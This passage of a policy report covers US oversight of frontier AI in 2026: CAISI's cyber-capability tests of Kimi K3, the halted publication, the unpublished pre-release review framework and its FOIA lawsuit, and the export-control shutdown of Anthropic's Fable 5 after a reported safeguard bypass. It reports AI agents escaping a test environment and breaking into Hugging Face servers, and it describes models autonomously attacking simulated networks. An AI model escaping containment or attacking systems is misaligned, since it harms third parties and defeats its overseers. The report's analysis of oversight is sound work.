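The next report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint one with Britain on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers used a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models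 reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The testers also ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The report advises caution because the network has no active defenders, alarms have no consequences, and there is a deliberate way in. It also warns that Kimi K3's overall score is less certain than the others because it comes from a single benchmark.

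The Kimi K3 report also contains some information about American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. The most capable of these models reached 28.5 steps on average. In earlier tests, four publicly released "closed-weight" models, which users cannot download, had completed the attack, and the best of them did so in six and seven of ten attempts. The report does not name any of these models or their developers, so a legislator can learn that the strongest models complete the attack more often than not, but not who made them. The names seem unlikely to help an attacker. The report as a whole suggests that CAISI can publish useful results on hacking without teaching anyone to hack, though the same may not be true of its weapons tests.

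### The halt to publication

Both July reports came out after the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. In April, the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, a company the administration was feuding with. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising where he had worked. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him.

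The announcement of 5 May then disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that White House officials had ordered the announcement taken down while they completed an executive order on AI security. The story cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter". The agreements were already public through news coverage, but the removal took down the official page where the government had stated the number of its evaluations.

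The same sources told the Journal that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. Trump had signed the order on 2 June, and it gave the security agencies a large role. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, and some resented the halt because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

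The White House did not give a reason for the halt in its reply to the Journal. Spokeswoman Liz Huston said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that "the entire administration is working closely together". She added that Cairncross was protecting the American people while promoting innovation.

There is a reasonable case for temporarily withholding hacking results. The order called for a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and officials may have wanted to decide what was secret before a civilian agency published more. But the reported instruction covered CAISI's model assessments in general, and this reason would not justify withholding the others.

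Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He supported the security agencies' involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His argument was mainly about competition. He wrote that published findings help American researchers and developers build better models and tests, and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

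The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed within a month, so the halt was not total. Both covered Chinese models, so neither showed how a named American developer's unreleased model had performed. No public source explains whether Budd's letter had any effect or whether the White House had exempted foreign models from the start.

Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation had covered censorship, but its key findings on GLM-5.2 do not mention it.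 Khanna asked Lutnick to provide, by 1 September, the specific justification for the halt, the missing announcement and the departure of both directors.

Fall had also left by then, having resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A department official indicated that Fall's appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

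CAISI still publishes advice on methods. In October, it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The guidance is for companies whose AI systems act against instructions during training or testing, and its last two recommendations are to notify the government and to share information publicly. By early December, NIST was also inviting comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Its news list showed no model assessment after Kimi K3's, though the list is incomplete.

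After the White House's instruction to halt, CAISI could no longer publish its results freely, even if the developer had no objection. In the terms of the German debate, CAISI had become a keeper of its own findings. The companies do not appear to have wanted this. OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve CAISI's role, and in the week of the order it called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities.

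### Closer to the White House

By October 2026 the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". The administration also planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed this from the news site The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. The official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the unit's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the unit.

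On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the unit's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

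An informal arrangement is harder to review than a formal one. With a published order, Congress would know who is responsible for the unit's findings and could call that person to explain them. If staff formally answer to NIST's director but take direction from the White House, each can refer questions to the other.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the unit's work, and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected to treating model safety as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He argued that this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such consequential decisions in public. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence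 and perhaps more money.

CAISI never had much formal independence. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss, and no statute sets out its duties. Its independence came from the customs of a civilian scientific agency, whose staff could publish what they measured. The critics have not identified any altered results. The halt does not appear to be a favour to industry, since OpenAI was defending CAISI and the officials behind the halt wanted to give security more weight. Trump's technology adviser David Sacks, however, had warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation.

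Political pressure could therefore distort how results are reported. Officials close to industry might play down an alarming result, and officials hostile to a particular company might exaggerate one. Burns's removal is a reason to take the second danger seriously. Publishing CAISI's figures would guard against both, because outside researchers could compare them with their own.

### What CAISI can do with what it knows

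Of the five powers of review, CAISI has seeing and checking in the fullest form. It can test unreleased models with weakened safeguards, using its own tasks and specialists from across the government. Transformer reported that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But CAISI sees only the models companies choose to give it, and it has little money. Congress allocates it $10 million a year, and a loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings the total for 2026 to about $15 million.

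CAISI can also question developers, and its agreements provide for sharing information. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company that declines to answer risks little beyond a strained relationship with the agency. Biden's order, by contrast, had entitled the government to test results and a description of how the company protected its model.

CAISI cannot delay a release or require a safeguard, and Transformer noted that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to heed its findings. The government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June. CAISI appears to have tested one of them only days earlier, and according to Transformer, its work had little influence on the decision.

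CAISI's remaining option is to take a worrying result to other agencies and to the White House, where officials have powers that it lacks. This is the best argument for moving its leaders closer to the president, since a warning is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act on it. But if those officials ignore the warning, CAISI's staff can no longer count on being able to publish it, and Congress and the public may never learn of it.

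## The unpublished US framework for testing models before release

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave developers a second way to show the government an unreleased model. The first is through CAISI, which works under agreements between the Commerce Department and individual companies. Security agencies lead the new arrangement. The White House has not published the document that sets out how the new arrangement works, but the order is public and lists what the document must cover.

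### Section 3 of the order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the official text of Executive Order 14409. Section 3 covers new models, and the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it the order's most consequential provision for AI developers. The section gave three departments 60 days to act: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency). They had to consult several others, including Cairncross, Kratsios and the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

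Clause (a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and for a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This phrase comes after wording about setting the threshold, so it could mean that the director sets the threshold, designates each model, or does both. Under any of these readings, nobody outside the executive branch takes part in the decision, and the clause gives developers no way to appeal it.

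The clause covers only hacking ability, so a model that could guide someone through growing a virus but was poor at breaking into networks would fall outside it. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the agencies to decide what is appropriate. There are good reasons to classify this part, since a developer that knew the exact tasks and the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign service could learn which hacking skills worry the NSA most.

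Clause (b) calls for the voluntary framework itself. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release "to other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early.

The order's second provision counts 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although many accounts shorten it to 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government's access can begin on 1 September, two months before the public release. If the 30 days ran back from the public release, access could not begin until 2 October, a day after the partners got the model. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the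 government two days would still comply with the clause.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". These terms protect the developer against theft, leaks and misuse by officials. The clause does not specify whether the nondisclosure requirements cover test results as well as the model, and the framework that would settle this is unpublished. If they do cover results, the agencies may not be allowed to share what they find.

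Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. A bank with early access can find and fix its own weaknesses before criminals get a similar tool. It also has a better model than its competitors for a while. The order gives no criteria for choosing who gets early access, and it neither includes nor excludes foreign governments.

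Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory requirement for licensing, preclearance or permits, so the section cannot be read as a power to block a release. The clause does not affect officials' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law against two of Anthropic's models. The order's general provisions also state that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that felt pressured to volunteer could not sue based on clause (c) alone. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026) advised businesses that voluntary AI governance was becoming a practical expectation even without a settled legal mandate.

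### What is known of the framework

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the 60-day deadline as 1 August. Before then, Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the three companies jointly submitted edits. Companies whose models the government would test therefore helped shape the testing rules, and the public has been unable to see their changes.

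On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline". *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the first three. The next day, officials went through the framework with several large technology companies in Washington. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

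Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns and litigates against what it sees as authoritarian tendencies in American government, later sued to obtain the framework. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed with the suit, summarises what people briefed on the White House meetings told Axios. They said the framework's definition of a covered frontier model includes closed-source systems whose advanced capabilities might endanger national security, but does not make clear what counts as "advanced" or as a danger.

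That definition is broader than the order's, which concerns only cyber capabilities. The framework may extend to biology and chemistry, or the people who described it to reporters may have summarised it loosely. A developer whose model is strong in virology but weak in hacking would need to know whether the framework covers it.

The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. Officials can test an open model once it is out, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But the developer cannot recall it, so testing before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. Within days, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

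During the 30-day review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who used it and restricted access for the developer's own employees. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single office, would carry out the review. That could bring in more expertise, but it also makes it harder for an overseer to identify who is responsible for a result.

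The names of the participating developers, the criteria for trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement remain unpublished. The White House also has not explained what happens when a review finds something alarming. The developer might only get advice, as it does from CAISI, or officials might use other powers.

### Objections and the administration's reply

Many of the critics accept that the tests should be secret but object to hiding the rules. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The signatories of a 9 September letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), also allowed that the administration might have legitimate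 reasons to withhold some portions of the framework. They still wanted it published, arguing that a confidential process that gives the government priority access to powerful models raises questions of accountability.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit on 1 September, makes the most detailed case. The group argued that a company left out of the framework cannot find out why, and that independent software developers have no apparent way to become trusted partners. Businesses that buy AI services cannot tell whether their suppliers have privileged access. If officials picked partners as a favour or under a foreign government's influence, outsiders would have no criteria to judge the choice by.

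Protect Democracy had a particular reason to worry about favouritism. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. The feud with Anthropic makes the concern more than theoretical, though nobody has shown that the feud affected a review under the framework.

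The complaint also argues that keeping the framework unpublished hinders safety research. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work. Outside researchers could therefore study the failure about six weeks after it happened, but they could not learn whether the government's new review tests for that kind of failure, or whether the fixes they were devising would duplicate or conflict with its requirements.

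The administration has given two reasons for secrecy, the first of which is national security. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports the White House's position that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. This is a persuasive reason to withhold the benchmark, but Protect Democracy's complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the process and criteria for granting access.

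The second reason, which The Daily Signal relayed, is that the document was still evolving. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the framework was complete. Later versions might differ, but agencies often publish rules and then amend them, and companies were already being asked to decide whether to take part.

The case for keeping the partners' names secret is stronger, because a published list of businesses that hold an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities would show thieves where to look for it. Publishing the criteria would carry little of that risk, since it would hardly help an attacker to learn that a partner must, say, operate critical infrastructure and pass a security inspection.

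### The request and the lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to answer and must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the requester can sue. The Act does not cover Congress or the president's closest advisers. ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios directs, both belong to the Executive Office of the President, but Congress created them, and both have written or proposed regulations for handling requests under the Act.

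On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to these two offices, to the Treasury and to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asks for the complete text of the framework and for records identifying the participating companies and the legal authority. It also asks for the same three kinds of record about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities with industry's help and coordinates repairs. The White House had announced GOLD EAGLE in July under another section of the order.

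The group asked for priority treatment, which the Act allows if the requester mainly disseminates information and the public urgently needs to know about government activity. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not answer that request within the ten days allowed. The science office asked the group to resubmit its records request by another route. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". A sworn declaration from Protect Democracy (2026) quotes the rest of the reply, in which ONCD promised that after its review the records "will be immediately released subject to FOIA Exemptions", which turned out to cover all of them.

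Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before the court decides the case. The order would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over whatever was not exempt by 30 September.

The Protect Democracy memorandum concedes that such injunctions are uncommon in these cases, but cites several. In 2006, for instance, a judge ordered the Justice Department to speed up its processing of a request about the legal basis for warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings on it. The group argued that its request was at least as urgent. New models appeared every few weeks, and each might be reviewed under the unpublished rules. The law that protects companies from liability when they share information with GOLD EAGLE was also due to expire on 30 September,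 and Congress was debating an extension without having seen the clearinghouse's terms.

An order of this kind makes an agency work faster but does not remove the exemptions from disclosure. The agencies here responded quickly but revealed little. By 15 September, the science office had produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they were almost entirely blacked out. They showed that, as expected, Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that she expected to agree a timetable for further records very soon.

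On the same day, the two sides filed a joint report with the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the legal authority for both programmes, the documents that identified trusted partners, and whatever the government had given AI companies about the terms of GOLD EAGLE. It dropped its general request for records identifying participating developers.

ONCD answered on 30 October on behalf of all four agencies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. If that agreement was the timetable El-Mallawany had expected, it set when the agencies had to answer but left them free to claim exemptions.

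### The 30 withheld records

The letter came with a "Vaughn index", named after a 1973 case, which lists each record an agency is withholding and the exemption it claims. The website Bot Mutiny described both documents in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). ONCD withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

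| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Even a list like this gives outsiders some information about what remains secret. Before 30 October, they did not know the framework's title or that it was only seven pages long. The dates show that officials were clearing partners for early access by 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, and were still doing so in mid-September. ONCD also wrote in the index that the partners' names derive from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to it. If partners come only from those lists, a hospital or software project that is not already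 a customer of one of those companies may be unable to get early access.

Two of the four requests produced little. In response to the request for the legal authority, the government pointed to the draft executive order, which includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law. It listed no separate legal opinion. The index contains no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Such terms may not exist in writing, or the search may have missed them.

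### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 covers national security information. An executive order must allow officials to keep the information secret for the sake of defence or foreign policy, and they must have properly classified it under that order. ONCD claimed this exemption for the framework and the partner records, but not for the draft order. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter warned that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

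Exemption 3 brings in certain secrecy rules from other federal laws, according to the Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026). ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also protects companies taking part in GOLD EAGLE. The Act encourages companies to tell the government about "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or a flaw in a program, and "defensive measures" against them. The government must withhold information it receives this way from FOIA requesters.

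The law does not clearly cover these records. Officials wrote the framework, even if companies edited it, and rules for reviewing an AI model do not look much like a report of a software flaw. A list of customers is not obviously a threat indicator either. ONCD might argue that giving a bank early access to a model is a defensive measure, but the law protects measures shared with the government, and the partner records are messages from the government to the companies.

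Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside. ONCD applied it only to the partner records, where its case is plausible. Companies usually keep their customer lists private, and might stop supplying them if competitors could request them. But these records also contain the government's own decisions about who may have early access. Germany's constitutional court held in the banking case that an authority's own conduct is not a company's trade secret. American law is different, but a judge could similarly ask which parts of a partner list are the company's information and which are the government's decisions.

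Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. ONCD invoked the privileges for communications with the president and close advisers, deliberation before a decision, and advice from lawyers. The draft order fits the last two well because officials wrote it nine days before the president signed the final version, and it includes lawyers' discussion of what the law allows.

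The claim of privilege is weaker for the framework. The Supreme Court held in a 1975 case about the federal labour board that the privilege for deliberation does not cover a settled policy that an agency applies. The White House had called the framework complete, although the claim that it was still evolving would help the government. Sharing the framework with companies creates a further problem, because the exemption covers only documents that stay within or between agencies. In 2001, the Supreme Court refused to extend it to papers that Native American tribes had exchanged with the Interior Department while pursuing their own interests. AI companies also have their own interests, so if officials gave them the version dated 31 July, it would be hard to call that version an internal document.

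The presidential privilege may be the government's best argument under this exemption, because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege". The privilege could still apply if the president's closest advisers asked for the document to help him make a decision. But rules for companies are further from presidential advice than a memo to the president is.

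The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026) describes a refusal in another case. Two non-profits said that the Justice Department had used the presidential privilege to withhold a memo by Pam Bondi, then attorney general, giving the legal justification for Trump to accept a jet from Qatar. An unnamed White House official defended the refusal as "standard procedure" for memos in which cabinet secretaries advise the president. By contrast, the framework's title and purpose suggest that its main readers were developers rather than the president.

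### From unclassified to a national security secret

ONCD's use of Exemption 1 for the framework surprised people who had followed the story since August. The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. When Axios asked about the framework on 3 August, the White House official said the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. That reply makes little sense unless the official thought the framework, or much of it, was unclassified. Less than three months later, ONCD withheld all seven pages, partly as national security secrets.

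The official may have been wrong. Press officers do not always know how a document is marked, and this one was speaking informally about "things", not specifically about the seven pages. The framework may also contain a few classified passages, such as a description of the threshold. That would reconcile the two positions, but an agency would normally have to release the rest, and ONCD said it could not separate any part for release.

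Officials may also have classified the document after the remark. The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 allows them to classify a record even after someone has requested it, if they consider each document individually and a senior official directs the decision. Bot Mutiny's account doesn't date the classification. If it came after 7 August, the judge would want to know who decided on it and what had changed since the companies saw the text.

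Sharing a document with companies does not prove that it was unclassified, since their staff can hold security clearances. This matters more for the 28 partner records, most of which are emails to AI companies. If officials sent them through a secure system to people with clearances, the claim that the names are classified may be true. If they used ordinary email, they either mishandled secrets or did not regard the names as classified at the time.

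The remark alone is unlikely to force the framework's release. American courts generally find that officials have waived secrecy only when an official source has already made the same information public, and the White House official gave a view of the document's status without disclosing its contents. Protect Democracy can still cite the remark as a reason for a judge to examine the government's explanation more closely.

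### What a judge can review

The Act requires the agency to justify each withholding, and the judge decides afresh whether it has done so. In practice, judges give considerable weight to sworn statements from security officials. According to Justice Department guidance, courts will rule for an agency if its statements explain the secrecy in reasonable detail, show that the material logically falls within the exemption, and are not undercut by contrary evidence or signs of bad faith.

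The Justice Department's *Project Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* summarises a typical ruling from the same court, issued in September 2025, on records about how the Defense Intelligence Agency analyses data it gathers from commercial sources. The judge accepted Exemptions 1 and 3 based on the agency's index and a declaration, which explained that the withheld passages would reveal intelligence sources and methods. That agency had released the parts it could separate. ONCD has to explain why a policy document contains no heading, definition or description of procedure that it could safely release.

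If the written explanations leave doubts, the judge may read the records in private. The Act permits but does not require this, and judges often avoid it when there are thousands of pages, but sixty pages would take only an afternoon. The judge could see whether the framework contains sensitive details of the tests or mostly describes deadlines and paperwork, and could order the release of some paragraphs while protecting others. However, the requester's lawyers cannot point out what the judge has missed in a private reading. For example, a judge might not recognise that a bland sentence about "refusals" determines whether the government tests a model with its safeguards on.

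The judge can also order a better search if the first one looks inadequate, and the missing GOLD EAGLE terms give Protect Democracy grounds to ask for one. But the court cannot decide in this case whether the framework is sensible or whether officials reviewed any model properly. Protect Democracy could obtain every page it requested without learning any test results, because it never asked for them.

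As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, and none had been reported by early December. The judge has fewer options than the German court in the banking case, which could approve giving an answer to parliament but not to the public. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anything released to one requester is effectively public, so a judge cannot let a suitable overseer read the material in confidence. The Act's exemptions do not authorize withholding information from Congress, but members who want the seven pages have to obtain them by other means.

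## How the US government acted on Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Neither CAISI's agreements nor Executive Order 14409 lets officials block a model. Yet on 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

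Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American and British officials, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

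### From a warning to a shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-powered hacking could harm the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

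The next day, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. According to the source, the government cited a "national security threat" but did not explain it. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a narrow bypass did not justify pulling a product from all its users.

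Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back once he realised what the letter meant, and that Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

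The administration had been considering export controls for weeks. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review, traces the idea to a dispute over Glasswing. The story is based partly on two unnamed White House officials. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive access to Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had it, and took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted to impose controls then, but others in the administration urged caution. A person close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had not withheld the South Korean company's name and had quickly cut off that company's access.

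Amazon's warning may therefore have triggered the decision without being the main reason for it. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also tied the controls to fears about who was using Mythos. This matters for judging the role of evaluations because testing Fable 5's safeguards cannot show whether Anthropic chose its Mythos partners carefully.

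### The legal power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

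The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

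The regulation fits the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also did not specify the military intelligence uses that the models made possible.

Lawyers also questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many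 members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still considered the legal basis plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, including some hacking tools, so some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers. But Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

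Amazon's finding could support only part of the order. It showed that some users might get answers from Fable 5 that Anthropic meant to block, but not that a foreign intelligence service was likely to do so. It also had little bearing on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected organisations.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June. White House officials at first told WIRED that they would allow a new release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

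The government eventually accepted less than it had wanted. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

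Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. In his earlier letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate. Anthropic publicly promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing power. It also promised to notify the government of significant bypasses. Outsiders cannot tell whether these promises are all the commitments Lutnick had in mind.

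### What part the evaluations played

CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown. Transformer judged that the test carried little weight, even though CAISI's director, Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Nobody has published the findings, so it is unclear whether officials overrode a reassuring result, had already heard a warning from CAISI, or received nothing relevant to the dispute.

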